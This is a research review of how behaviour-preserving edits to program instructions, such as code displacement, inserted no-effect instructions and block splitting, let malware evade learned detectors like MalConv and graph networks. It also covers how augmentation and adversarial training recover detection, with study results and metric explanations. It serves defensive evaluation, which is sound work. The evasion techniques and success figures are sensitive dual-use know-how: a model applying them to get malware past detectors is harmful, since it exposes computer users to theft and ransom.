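# Small changes to program instructions and learned malware detectors: how much detection is lost, and how much augmentation restores

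## How detectors read program instructions, and how evasion is measured

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data, encrypting files for ransom or giving an outsider control of a machine. Antivirus products have long relied on signatures, which are patterns that analysts extract from known malware, each matching a small family of programs. Signatures miss malware that no analyst has collected yet, and new malware appears constantly. *Bytes to Threats* (Eljamal and Hendawi, 2026) cites a count by the security company Kaspersky of 467,000 malicious files a day in 2024. Researchers have therefore trained statistical models on large collections of malicious and benign programs, hoping that the models will also recognise malware that was not in the training data.

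Learned malware detectors classify a program by its measurable properties, called features. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) divides these into dynamic features, which come from running the program in an isolated environment, and static features, which come from the file itself. Running every file is slow, and some malware behaves differently when it detects an analysis environment. Static detectors avoid both problems, but they judge a program by its form, and programs that differ in form can behave identically. An attacker can therefore change a program's form to try to evade a static detector while keeping its behaviour. Research on such changes measures how much they reduce detection, and how much of the loss a detector recovers when its developers train it on altered programs. Most of this research concerns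 Windows programs in the Portable Executable format (.exe and .dll files), and a smaller part concerns Android apps.

### From bytes to an opcode sequence

A compiled program is a file of bytes, some of which are machine instructions. An instruction consists of an opcode, which specifies the operation, and usually one or more operands, which specify the data or its location. In an instruction that adds 4 to a register (a small storage slot inside the processor), "add" is the opcode, and the register and the number 4 are the operands.

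Disassembly turns the bytes back into instructions. This is difficult on the x86 processors that run most Windows machines, because an instruction can take anything from 1 to 15 bytes. *Evaluating Disassembly Errors With Only Binaries* (Wijayadi, Yap and colleagues, 2025) describes two general approaches. A linear sweep starts at the beginning of a region of code and decodes one instruction after another. Where the programmer or compiler has placed data among the code, it decodes the data as instructions, though on x86 it tends to start decoding correctly again after a while. Recursive descent starts at the program's entry point and follows the jumps and calls, so it can avoid embedded data, but it may miss code that the program reaches through an address computed only at run time. *SoK* (2020), a comparison of nine disassembly tools, found both strategies in use, and at least one tool that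 combined them. No tool is right every time. Code and data look alike in a file, and a malware author can exploit that to make disassembly arbitrarily difficult. Packing hides the instructions altogether by compressing or encrypting a program's code until it runs.

Converting disassembled code to an opcode sequence mostly means deleting parts of it. Lu (2019), in *Malware Detection with LSTM using Opcode Language*, ran Windows files through a commercial disassembler, kept only the section that holds instructions, and dropped all operands and any entries that only mark data or alignment. Removing rare opcodes left a vocabulary of 391. Dropping operands loses information, but it also means that an edit that changes only operands leaves the opcode sequence unchanged, while a detector that works on the bytes receives a different input.

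### Four kinds of detector

The oldest approach counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive opcodes. A program's n-gram counts form a list of numbers, or feature vector, that an ordinary classifier can take as input. Counting works because opcode distributions in malware differ statistically from those in benign software, as Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*. The counts discard all order beyond n, and the number of possible n-grams grows quickly as n rises. With 391 opcodes, there are 152,881 possible 2-grams and nearly 60 million 3-grams. Counts can still be competitive on small collections. In a student report, *OpCode-Based Malware Classification Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning Techniques*, Saini, Gupta and Soni (2025) sorted malware into families, which is a different task from detection. A linear classifier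 on 1-gram and 2-gram counts reached 66.4% accuracy, against 62.1% for a neural network on the opcode sequences.

Neural networks that read opcodes learn which runs of opcodes matter. *Data Augmentation for Opcode Sequence Based Malware Detection* (McLaughlin and Martinez del Rincon, 2021) uses a small convolutional network on Android apps. The network turns each opcode into a learned list of eight numbers (an embedding), then slides 64 filters along the sequence, each covering eight opcodes. It keeps only each filter's strongest response in the program, a step called max-pooling, and a final layer turns the 64 responses into a probability that the app is malicious. Lu's network is recurrent, so it processes opcodes one by one and carries a running state forward. One layer condenses each function of the program into a vector, and a second layer processes those vectors in order. Inserting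 an opcode therefore changes a few windows in the convolutional network but can change every later state in the recurrent network.

Raw-byte detectors work on a file's bytes without disassembling them. The usual test model is MalConv, which Raff, Barker and colleagues built to process files of about two million bytes and described in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017). MalConv turns each byte into a learned vector, because numerically close byte values need not have similar meanings. It then applies 128 filters to non-overlapping 500-byte stretches and max-pools the results. Raff and colleagues expected the learned vectors to make the model somewhat robust to small changes in byte values, unlike byte n-grams, which depend on exact matches. Newer designs replace the convolutions with a transformer. Eljamal and Hendawi's version, trained on 50,000-byte inputs, reached 98.35% accuracy,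 compared with 95.71% for MalConv and 97.98% for AvastNet, another convolutional raw-byte network.

Graph networks keep the program's branching structure by reading it as a control flow graph. Each node in the graph is a basic block, a run of instructions with no branch inside it, and an edge joins two blocks wherever execution can pass from one to the other. The network in *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks* (Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2026) starts each node with the sum of the numerical encodings of its instructions. Over several rounds, it updates each node's numbers from those of its neighbours, then classifies the program from the result. A sum does not depend on order, so shuffling instructions within a block leaves the node's starting value unchanged. Inserting or substituting an instruction changes that value,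 and adding a jump changes the graph itself.

### Edits that keep a program working

A behaviour-preserving change is an edit that leaves what the program does when run unchanged. Many of the techniques come from software protection, where developers vary the layout of a program to frustrate attackers who would reuse pieces of its code. The main classes are these:

- Inserting instructions with no effect adds instructions that together leave memory and registers as they were; *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) calls them semantic no-operations.
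- Substituting equivalents replaces instructions with others that produce the same result.
- Reordering changes the sequence of instructions that do not depend on one another, or of whole blocks, as in the block reordering that *Fool Me If You Can* (2026) applies to programs.
- Displacement moves pieces of code to another part of the file and fills the gaps left behind.

Byte appending adds bytes that the processor never executes and changes no instructions. It does not affect an opcode sequence drawn only from the code section, but it may affect a raw-byte detector. Studies of raw-byte detectors usually divide code edits into in-place rewriting, which replaces or reorders instructions without moving the code elsewhere, and code displacement, which does move it. They limit displacement and appending by a budget, the share of file size that the edit may add. Lucas, Pai and colleagues used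 budgets of 1%, 3% and 5% in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023). In-place rewriting has no such budget because the number of safe replacements in a program already limits it.

Lucas and colleagues warn that changing a single byte without regard to the others would probably make the whole program useless. Instructions vary in length, so one wrong byte can make the processor misread where the following instructions begin. Jumps and calls refer to addresses, and the file's header contains pointers to the rest of the file, so moving a function breaks the program unless every reference to it is updated. Ling and colleagues distinguish three requirements for an altered file. It must still follow the Windows format, run, and do its original harm. Flipping a byte in the data section usually keeps the format valid but may well crash the program.

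It is uncertain whether an edit has met the last two requirements. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, point out that no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so researchers instead test by running both versions and comparing them. Ling and colleagues object that many papers do only limited checking before claiming that behaviour is preserved. Lucas and colleagues found that the attack software they built on sometimes transformed the same bytes twice in one pass, which may have broken some programs. They fixed the fault and saw no noticeable drop in attack success.

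### One inserted instruction, counted in 2-grams

A program fragment with the opcodes load, add, compare, jump contains three 2-grams: load–add, add–compare and compare–jump. Inserting a move between add and compare removes add–compare, adds add–move and move–compare, and leaves the other two 2-grams unchanged.

The same count works for any n. Inserting one opcode breaks the n−1 n-grams that spanned the insertion point and creates n that contain the new opcode, one for each position it can occupy. This assumes at least n−1 opcodes on each side of the insertion point. For example, an insertion removes three 4-grams and adds four. Longer n-grams capture more of a program's logic, but each edit changes more of them.

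How far this moves a detector depends on the weights. A linear classifier multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds up the products, so here, before any rescaling of the counts, the score changes by

w(add–move) + w(move–compare) − w(add–compare).

An edit that changes three 2-gram counts in a program of 10,000 opcodes, which has 9,999 2-grams, usually has a negligible effect on the detector's score. The effect is large only if the detector gives one of those three 2-grams a large weight. An unguided change, made without reference to the detector, would involve such a 2-gram only by chance, whereas a guided change is selected because it lowers a particular detector's suspicion score. Both kinds can use the same classes of edit.

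### Threshold, detection rate and attack success rate

A detector outputs a score, and its operator picks a threshold above which a file counts as malicious. Lu gives the standard formulas for the two resulting rates. The true positive rate, or detection rate, is detected malware divided by all malware, TP/(TP+FN). The false positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is benign files flagged divided by all benign files, FP/(FP+TN). Lowering the threshold raises both. Since most files on most computers are benign, even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Studies of malware detectors commonly report the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or one benign file in a thousand.

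Lucas and colleagues' test set, used here as a worked example, held 13,926 benign and 13,906 malicious files. A 0.1% limit on false alarms allows 13 of them, so the threshold is set so that 13 benign files score above it. At that threshold, their MalConv model detected 96.08% of the malware, or about 13,361 files. Suppose, for illustration, that someone then alters the malicious files and achieves an attack success rate of 50%.

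| Figure | Calculation | Result | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 13 / 13,926 | just under 0.1% | all benign files |
| Detection rate before | 13,361 / 13,906 | 96.08% | all malicious files |
| Attack success rate (assumed) | 6,680 / 13,361 | 50% | malicious files already detected |
| Detection rate after | 6,681 / 13,906 | 48.04% | all malicious files |

The attack success rate is calculated only over malicious files that the detector caught before the change, whereas the detection rate is calculated over all malicious files. The detection rate after the change therefore equals the initial rate multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. With an initial detection rate of 60% and an attack success rate of 50%, the detector still catches 30% of the malware, not the 10% that subtraction would give. The error from subtracting grows as the initial detection rate falls.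 A poor detector can also have a low attack success rate. For example, a detector that catches 20% of malware and loses a tenth of those detections under attack misses 82% of the malware.

The multiplication also assumes that the attacker can alter every detected file, but the published attacks work only on some files. Lucas and colleagues required files that were unpacked, that their tools could disassemble, and that the original model already classified correctly with high confidence, which left 8,576 of the 13,906 malicious test files. If the attacker could alter only those files, a 50% success rate would remove 4,288 detections and leave a detection rate of about 65%.

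Their attack success rates come from 100 malicious files, each under 512 kilobytes, which they reused from earlier work to make the results comparable. With 100 files, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way from the choice of files alone. The team ran each attack five times, which averages out the randomness of the attack but not the randomness from the choice of files.

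Overall accuracy does not show how well a detector works at a low false-alarm rate. Eljamal and Hendawi's transformer, the most accurate of the three models they compared, raised 253 false alarms on 13,022 benign files. That is 1.94%, about nineteen times a 0.1% limit. Among files whose bytes look most random, as compressed or encrypted files do, the rate was 14.24%. Lu's collection contained 969 malicious files and 123 benign ones, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 89% accuracy. The test portion had only about 37 benign files, too few to measure detection at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, since a single false alarm is 2.7%. Raff and Nicholas describe a common practice in which researchers label files by antivirus verdicts and discard those on which the products disagree, which removes the hardest cases and inflates the measured accuracy.

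### What the attacker knows and what the attacker alters

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what access the attacker had. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines white-box access as full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and training settings. With black-box access, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit files and observe the output, which may be a numerical score or only a verdict. Gray-box access covers everything in between, such as knowing a network's design but not its learned parameters. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and justifies white-box tests as a way to measure the worst case. Lucas and colleagues assumed white-box access throughout, so their success rates describe an attacker who has a copy of the detector. Few real attackers have one, although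 someone who can buy the product and probe it at length may gain some of the same knowledge.

The other condition is what the attacker changes. In a feature-level ("feature space") test, a researcher alters the vector of numbers that the classifier receives. In a file-level ("problem space") test, the researcher alters a working program and then extracts the numbers again. The feature-level test is far easier because it is ordinary optimisation, but its result cannot always be turned back into a program. Pierazzi and colleagues explain that many programs can share one vector and some vectors correspond to no program. In the 2-gram example, one can lower the count for add–compare by one on paper and leave every other count alone, but the insertion that removes add–compare from the fragment adds two other 2-grams. These unwanted by-products, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features,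 may push the score the wrong way.

They also list what a file-level study should state: which edits it allows, how it checks that the program's behaviour is preserved, whether the edited file would look plausible to a human analyst, and whether simple preprocessing, such as deleting code that never runs, would undo the change. Developers can still use a feature-level result to judge how sensitive a model is, but it probably overestimates how much real malware would get through, because it counts changes that nobody could make to a working file.

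### Training on altered programs

Data augmentation is a standard remedy for a model that has learned accidental details of its training set. The developer adds modified copies of the training examples with the original labels, as when an image classifier trains on mirrored photographs of cats. Random augmentation of programs can use random edits that preserve behaviour, but the copies need not run, because the detector never executes them. McLaughlin and Martinez del Rincon replaced opcodes at random or blanked them out, knowing that naive substitution may break a program. In guided augmentation, the developer alters the copies where the model is most sensitive, and these copies need not run either.

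In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly generates working examples that fool the current version of the model and trains it on them with their correct labels, so the examples change as the model does. NIST counts this among the most promising defences, but notes that it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and takes a lot of computation, because new examples must be generated throughout training. For program files, this computation was long impractical. Lucas and colleagues calculated that one pass through their training data with the original in-place rewriting attack would take about 31 years of computation. They made it feasible by limiting the attack to a few rounds, speeding up the software and spreading the work over more than 140 parallel processes. Certified defences prove that a verdict cannot change within a stated number of edits, called the certified radius, rather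 than relying on a measured success rate.

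## Changes made without looking at the detector

The simplest robustness test is to disguise malware with generic obfuscation, which changes the code without guidance from the detector, and count how many files the detector still catches. This resembles what many malware authors do, since they obfuscate to get past signatures and human analysts and may never see the learned detector that eventually scans their files.

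### Viruses that rewrite themselves

Metamorphic viruses rewrite their own code each time they spread, so every copy behaves the same but has different instructions. Mark Stamp's group at San José State University studied whether opcode statistics could identify such viruses when signatures could not. In *Hunting for Metamorphic Engines*, Stamp and Wong (2006) ran three commercial virus scanners on 37 viruses from four virus-construction kits. Two scanners caught 17 of them and the third caught 27, but none caught any of the ten viruses from the kit that varied its output most. Pairs of viruses from that kit were about 10% alike on average, measured by matching stretches of opcodes, compared with about 35% for pairs of ordinary programs.

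The group's alternative was a hidden Markov model, which treats an opcode sequence as the output of a process that moves between a few unobserved states, each producing opcodes with its own probabilities. Training adjusts the probabilities to make the training sequences as likely as possible. In a master's thesis, *Analysis and Detection of Metamorphic Computer Viruses* (2006), Wong trained such models on 160 viruses from the most variable kit. A file's score was the logarithm of its probability under the model, divided by its number of opcodes so that long and short files were comparable. Wong tested each model on 40 other viruses from the kit, 40 benign programs and 25 viruses from other kits. With suitable thresholds, most of the 25 models detected over 90% of the kit's viruses and wrongly flagged under 10% of the other files. Stamp and Wong report that the models separated every benign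 program from the kit's viruses, so the false alarms were apparently viruses from other kits.

The comparison with the scanners is uneven, because the models had been trained on 160 viruses from the kit. Stamp and Wong thought the models succeeded because the viruses were "too different" from normal programs. Rewriting had made the copies differ from one another, but they still did not resemble benign software.

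Lin (2009), in *Hunting for Undetectable Metamorphic Viruses*, built a virus generator to defeat detectors based on hidden Markov models, and the existing models could not detect its output. Toderici (2012), in *Chi-Squared Distance and Metamorphic Virus Detection*, used a modified version that added no-effect code, code copied from benign programs, or both, in steps of 10% up to 40%, and measured the loss of detection at each step. The test counts as unguided because Toderici fixed the amounts of change in advance, although Lin had designed the original generator to defeat this type of detector.

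Toderici compared the hidden Markov model with a simpler detector that uses only opcode frequencies. The simpler detector computes the chi-squared distance between the frequencies in the file and those in the training data. For each opcode, it squares the difference between the two frequencies and divides by the training frequency, then it sums the results over all opcodes.

| Detector and training data | Unaltered viruses | 40% no-effect code | 40% copied benign code |
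|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model, unaltered viruses | 99.75% | 90.25% | 77.25% |
| Chi-squared, unaltered viruses | 99.50% | 77.82% | 76.84% |
| Hidden Markov model, viruses with 10% no-effect code | 99.50% | 100.00% | 76.75% |
| Hidden Markov model, viruses with 10% copied code | 62.25% | 71.25% | 57.00% |
| Chi-squared, viruses with 10% copied code | 96.25% | 87.50% | 86.75% |

The figures are accuracies on 40 viruses and 40 benign programs, so guessing would score 50%. They somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, because Toderici used whichever threshold gave the best accuracy in each test.

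Training on viruses with added no-effect code, an early case of random augmentation, removed the loss caused by no-effect code but did not reduce the loss caused by copied code. Training on viruses with copied code made the hidden Markov model worse even on unaltered viruses. A likely reason is that the copied code came from the same 40 benign programs used in the test, so the model learned to associate their code with viruses. The chi-squared detector performed much better after the same training.

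The hidden Markov model did best when Toderici trained it on benign programs alone and treated unlikely files as viruses. Its accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 99.17% for every combination of changes. But that test had only eight benign files and 40 viruses, so a detector that flagged every file would have scored 83%.

### Random changes to Windows and Linux malware

Park, Khan and Yener (2019), in *Generation & Evaluation of Adversarial Examples for Malware Obfuscation*, applied five classes of random change to test files from a Microsoft malware-classification contest. Their classifier, the contest's top-scoring entry, sorts malware into nine families and was 98.62% accurate on unaltered files. Three classes of change lowered accuracy only slightly, to 97.36% after substituting equivalent instructions, 97.52% after disguising constants and 98.45% after reordering whole functions. Randomly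 inserting code that has no effect lowered accuracy to 87.98%, a fall of 10.6 points (the paper's text gives 11.3%, which does not match its own figures). Mixing the control flow, which shuffles pieces of code and links them with extra jumps, lowered it to 39.46%.

Reordering whole functions disturbs only the few n-grams that cross a function boundary, while scattered insertions and jumps break n-grams throughout the file. This probably explains part of the pattern, since a similar classifier that Park and colleagues built from leading contest entries uses opcodes and 4-grams along with image features.

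These accuracies are for sorting malware into families. A file assigned to the wrong family might still be recognisable as malware, so the loss in detection could be smaller. The team also could not easily have confirmed that the altered files worked, because the contest files lack the complete headers that Windows needs to load a program.

A follow-up from the same university measured detection itself. Park, Powers and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Obfuscated Malware Detection for Low Powered IoT Devices*, wanted a detector light enough for small connected devices, and tested theirs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. It records how often each opcode follows each other opcode:

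p(x, y) = T(x, y) / T(x)

T(x, y) is the number of times opcode y comes directly after opcode x, and T(x) is the number of 2-grams that begin with x. The values are therefore 2-gram counts rescaled to probabilities. One version of the detector also follows jumps and calls, so its pairs are closer to the order in which the program would run the opcodes.

The collection contained 2,407 benign and 3,008 malicious Linux files. The team trained on 70% of the files without altering them, then applied one to four random rounds of obfuscation to the malicious test files. The rounds used no-effect code, function reordering, instruction substitution and control-flow mixing.

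| Measure | Unaltered malware | Obfuscated malware |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.26% | 93.18% |
| Malware missed | 1.04% | 11.98% |
| Benign files flagged | 0.37% | 0.37% |

Accuracy fell by only six points, but the number of missed files rose from about 9 to about 108 of the roughly 900 malicious test files. The false-alarm rate stayed the same because the benign files had not changed. By the previous section's definition, random obfuscation had an attack success rate of about 11%. An older method that the team tested for comparison missed 1.2% of the malware before obfuscation and 13.1% after.

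Because each file received a random mixture of changes, the results do not show which class of change caused the loss in detection. Some of the loss may also come from the tools. For malware without available source code, Park and colleagues translated the compiled program into an intermediate form and rebuilt it, which can alter its opcodes even without obfuscation. They do not report a control group of files that they rebuilt but did not obfuscate.

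### Which changes defeat which detectors

Recent tests still show both small and large losses. *DWFS-Obfuscation* (2025), a paper on sorting Android malware into families, reports 95.56% accuracy on plain samples and 92.48% on obfuscated ones. The researchers drew the two sets independently, so some of the difference may come from the programs themselves. In *Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning* (2026), generic changes to instructions, system calls and timing cut one detector's average accuracy from 78.4% to 59.9%. The researchers attribute the fall to the detector's reliance on static signatures. They were testing it as a rival to their own system, so they had little reason to tune it.

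*When Does Wasm Malware Detection Fail?* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2025) separates the effects of program changes by type of change and by detector. It covers WebAssembly, a compact instruction format that lets web browsers run compiled programs at close to full speed. Attackers often use WebAssembly for cryptojacking, in which a web page mines cryptocurrency on a visitor's computer without permission.

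The team applied 22 classes of behaviour-preserving change, ten to the parts of a file outside its code and twelve to the code. They tested 43 cryptojackers on three specialised detectors, and 31 other malicious files on three neural networks that read raw bytes. They increased the amount of each change in ten steps and stopped when the detector labelled the file benign. Stopping there used a little feedback from the detector, but no score determined where the changes went.

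| Detector | What it examines | Changes that defeated it | Changes it largely withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minos | The file's bytes as a greyscale image | Inserted computations with discarded results (all 43 files); changes to functions and data | Inserted "do nothing" instructions (4 of 43 evaded) |
| MineSweeper | Counts of cryptographic instructions per function | Substitutes for those instructions; extra instructions of the same kind | All ten changes outside the code |
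| MinerRay | The program's control flow and meaning | Instruction substitution and indirect calls (about 74–95% of files); inserted instructions (30–36 of 43) | All ten changes outside the code |
| WasmGuard | Raw bytes, after adversarial training | Inserted computations (all 31); some substitutions | Changes outside the code |
| MalConv | Raw bytes | Inserted computations; extra function declarations (15 of 31) | Instruction substitution |
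| AvastNet | Raw bytes | Inserted computations (all 31); encrypted data (all 31) | Instruction substitution; "do nothing" instructions (2 of 31 evaded) |

The failures mostly follow from what each detector measures. MineSweeper recognises mining algorithms by how often certain instructions occur, so changing those counts defeats it and changes elsewhere have no effect. MinerRay's weakness is more surprising because it tries to analyse what the code does, which the edits do not change. Kim and colleagues suggest that its analysis does not handle enough different instructions or indirect calls, whose destinations the program looks up in a table.

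For the two general raw-byte networks, MalConv and AvastNet, the extent of the change mattered more than its meaning. Instruction substitution altered less than 7% of a file on average and affected neither network. Inserted computations could nearly triple a file's size, and they worked against both. The "do nothing" instruction is a single byte of very low value in WebAssembly, so it is almost invisible in Minos's greyscale image. AvastNet averages over the whole file, which dilutes the effect of such bytes when they are scattered. MalConv and AvastNet had accuracies of 99.87% and 99.93% on unaltered files, which did not indicate that they would fail on different changes.

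Adversarial training can make a detector robust only to the types of change used in that training. WasmGuard was adversarially trained on additions outside the code, and it withstood changes of that type. It had no adversarial training on changes to instructions, and inserted computations defeated it on every file. Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect when they retrained MalConv on 1,000 files with inserted computations. MalConv detected those files better but became weaker against one type of instruction substitution.

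Some of these changes are large, particularly the insertions that nearly tripled a file's size. They slow the program very little, however, because the browser's engine removes most of the useless code as it compiles the program. A detector might remove it too, but Kim and colleagues caution that it is often hard to tell which instructions someone has inserted. Their sample is also narrow, because the 31 non-cryptojackers came from a 1,503-file evaluation set that other researchers had made by automatically varying a small number of originals.

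### The same change, placed at random and by optimisation

A random test estimates the average result over the possible edits to a file, whereas an attacker who can search needs only one edit that works. If one edit in a thousand fools a detector, a single random attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time and an exhaustive search always succeeds. Repeated random attempts fall in between. For example, ten independent attempts with a 5% chance each would succeed about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The WebAssembly tests allow ten amounts of each change, so their results are not directly comparable with those from a single random alteration per file.

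Park and colleagues (2019) measured this gap by inserting no-effect code into the same kinds of file. They placed the code either at random or with an optimisation procedure meant to mislead a classifier. Three of their five classifiers treat a file's bytes as an image: a small convolutional network, LeNet5 and InceptionV3. The others were MalConv and a boosted decision tree model that uses opcodes, 4-grams and image features.

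| Classifier | Unaltered files | Random insertion | Optimised insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 85.1% | 20–30% | 0% |
| LeNet5 | 86.55% | 20–30% | 0% |
| InceptionV3 | 86.1% | 40–50% | 26.95% |
| Boosted trees | 99.0% | 80–85% | 0% |
| MalConv | 99.0% | 80–90% | 0% |

The image classifiers lost much of their accuracy to random insertion, probably because each added byte shifts everything after it in the image. MalConv and the boosted trees kept most of theirs, and would have looked fairly robust if the team had tested only random insertion. Optimised insertion reduced the accuracy of both to zero, although the team had optimised the files against the first two networks in the table and tested the other classifiers on the same files without further adjustment.

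The team also tried two defences on the image classifiers: a limited form of adversarial training, with a single round of retraining on misleading examples, and distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce the output probabilities of the first. They then built new misleading examples against the defended networks. The small network's accuracy on such examples was 6.50% without a defence, 7.78% after adversarial training and 7.45% after distillation. LeNet5 improved by similarly small amounts. InceptionV3's accuracy fell from 26.95% to about 6% with either defence, which Park and colleagues call surprising and do not explain. Because the retraining happened only once, the test is weak evidence about full adversarial training.

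Tests with random changes are still useful for estimating how much detection is lost when malware authors cannot probe the detector. A detector that fails such a test, as the image classifiers did, has a weakness that an attacker could trigger by accident. Passing is much weaker evidence that a detector is robust, as MalConv's results show. Measuring the worst case requires changes chosen against the detector itself, such as guided code displacement.

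## Changes chosen to mislead a particular detector

A guided attack tries changes that preserve the program's behaviour, keeps those that lower the detector's suspicion score, and stops once the file passes as benign. Early tests appended bytes to malicious files. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) optimised the appended bytes and got at most 60% of the files past MalConv. Because a defender can blank out bytes that never run, later researchers altered the instructions themselves.

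### Rewritten and displaced code against raw-byte detectors

*Malware Makeover* (Lucas, Sharif and colleagues, 2019, revised 2021) presents an attack that several later studies reuse or compare with their own. The attack combines in-place rewriting with code displacement. The team used it against MalConv, AvastNet and Endgame (a public network similar to MalConv), with the main data coming from 2020. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the team's own MalConv and AvastNet detected 96% and 95% of unaltered malware.

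The team tested the attacks on 100 unpacked malicious files, each under 512 kilobytes. Both networks the team had trained scored every file above the 0.1% threshold. Chance affects each attempt, so the team ran every white-box attack ten times and reported both the share of files that evaded detection at least once and the share of all attempts that succeeded.

To test whether guidance mattered, they also made 200 randomly altered variants of each file. For each detector, at most four files had any variant that evaded it. They tested these variants at a 1% false-alarm threshold, which is harder to evade than the 0.1% threshold they used for guided changes, so the threshold may explain part of the difference between random and guided changes.

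With white-box access, in-place rewriting alone worked on at most 52% of the files, a rate it reached against Endgame. Displacement worked on at least 92% of the files for every detector, even when it could add only 1% to a file's size. Larger size budgets mainly raised the share of attempts that succeeded. With both classes of change and a 5% budget, 97% of attempts succeeded against MalConv and 95% against AvastNet. When the threshold was so strict that the detectors would have flagged about a third of benign files, 92% of attempts still succeeded against MalConv and 90% against AvastNet.

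An attacker who could only submit files and read the score did almost as well against two of the three networks. Displacement with a 5% budget evaded MalConv on 95% of files, AvastNet on 92% and Endgame on 59%. White-box byte appending with the same budget succeeded at least 98% of the time, but blanking out the sections that hold no instructions defends against it and does not affect displaced code.

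The evidence that the altered files still worked is weaker. Lucas and colleagues tried ten altered benign programs by hand, ran a stress-testing tool's own tests after altering it, and ran ten malicious files in a sandbox, an isolated environment for observing programs. All ten malicious files contacted the same hosts and used the same files and system functions as before. With no failures in ten files, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

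### The same attack on other files and detectors

*On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* reports a larger trial of this attack, on files from a public malware collection. The researchers targeted three detectors in turn and tested each set of altered files on all three. The detectors were MalConv, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) trained on summary statistics of each file, and ssdeep, a fuzzy hash that compares a file piece by piece with known samples. The ssdeep database contained the original files, so ssdeep's detection rate started at 100%.

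| Target of the changes | Malicious files | Detection by MalConv | Detection by random forest | Detection by ssdeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv (white-box) | 2,765 | 80.1% → 38.2% | 77.1% → 73.8% | 100% → 97.1% |
| Random forest (black-box) | 1,148 | 84.3% → 84.3% | 60.1% → 46.3% | 100% → 95.8% |
| ssdeep (black-box) | 1,889 | 80.7% → 81.0% | 84.8% → 74.8% | 100% → 16.5% |

In each row, the targeted detector lost the most and the other two lost little or nothing. The changes exploit what one detector measures, and detectors with different inputs measure different things. On a common set of 606 malicious files, a majority vote of the three detectors caught 94.4% before the changes and still caught 76.4% after the files were altered to mislead MalConv.

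The drop in MalConv's detection rate from 80.1% to 38.2% corresponds to an attack success rate of about 52%, far below the 97% in *Malware Makeover*. The gap is probably partly because the researchers ran the attack for far fewer rounds, and because their MalConv flagged 8.2% of benign files, so its threshold was low and a file's score had to fall further to pass. They also discarded the files that the attack software could not finish processing, which were 18% of the malicious files when MalConv was the target and 66% when the random forest was. They do not report running the altered files.

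The attack was more effective at making benign files look malicious, raising MalConv's false-alarm rate from 8.2% to 81.8%. The majority vote did not prevent this, and its false-alarm rate on 101 benign files rose from 1% to 63%. Such changes could do indirect harm, because users who see many false alarms may ignore the detector or turn it off.

### Detectors that read control flow graphs

Rewriting that evades detectors that read raw bytes can leave a program's control flow graph almost unchanged. In *Semantics-preserving Reinforcement Learning Attack Against Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained two graph networks on 8,000 Windows programs, representing each basic block by its opcode counts. A black-box version of the *Malware Makeover* attack evaded the simpler network on 1.4% of malicious files and the more elaborate one on 6.6%. Reordering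 leaves the opcode counts unchanged, and displacement mostly adds blocks that contain a single jump or never run.

The team then inserted no-effect instructions into existing blocks, increasing the number of instructions by at most 5%. The attacker could see the detector's score. The table gives results for about 775 malicious files.

| How the insertions were chosen | Simpler network evaded | Elaborate network evaded | Instructions added (average) |
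|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 45.6% | 72.3% | 1.0% and 1.3% |
| By keeping those that lowered the score | 97.3% | 96.7% | 0.5% and 0.6% |
| By a program trained to choose them | 100% | 100% | about 0.2% |

Random insertion evaded detection much more often here than in the raw-byte tests, so these networks were fragile before anyone optimised against them. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the weakness to a few rare opcodes that occur at different rates in benign and malicious programs, a difference the networks had apparently learned. When the team randomly inserted only one kind of no-effect instruction at a time, the share of files that evaded the simpler network ranged from none to all, depending on the instruction.

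But Zhang and colleagues altered only the graphs, without building a working program. Their 100% is therefore a feature-level result, though a fairly realistic one, since the edits correspond to instructions that someone could add. Adding them to a real file would require moving other code and might add jumps that change the graph, and nobody measured whether the altered graphs would stay the same after that step.

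*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) presents an attack called MalGuise, which adds instructions that have no effect and splits basic blocks, so it changes both the contents and the shape of the program's control-flow graph. The researchers altered programs from a test set of 10,000 malicious ones and tried them on MalConv and two graph networks, Magic and MalGraph. MalGraph also uses the pattern of calls between functions. The attacker could see the detector's score in one scenario and only its verdict in the other.

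| Attack and access | MalGraph, 1% / 0.1% false alarms | Magic, 1% / 0.1% | MalConv, 1% / 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalGuise, score visible | 97.5% / 97.8% | 99.3% / 99.4% | 34.4% / 97.4% |
| MalGuise, verdict only | 96.8% / 96.5% | 99.3% / 99.1% | 31.4% / 88.0% |
| *Malware Makeover* attack, white-box | 15.6% / 52.3% | 12.8% / 40.1% | 12.0% / 39.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues' attack, score visible | 2.4% / 19.6% | 25.4% / 86.8% | does not apply |

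Hiding the detectors' scores from the attacker did little to protect the graph networks. Either part of the change alone succeeded less than 5% of the time against MalGraph and Magic, so the two parts depended on each other. Three general-purpose obfuscation and packing tools, applied without guidance, evaded these detectors at most 3.3% of the time at the 1% threshold, although one reached 39.8% against Magic at the 0.1% threshold.

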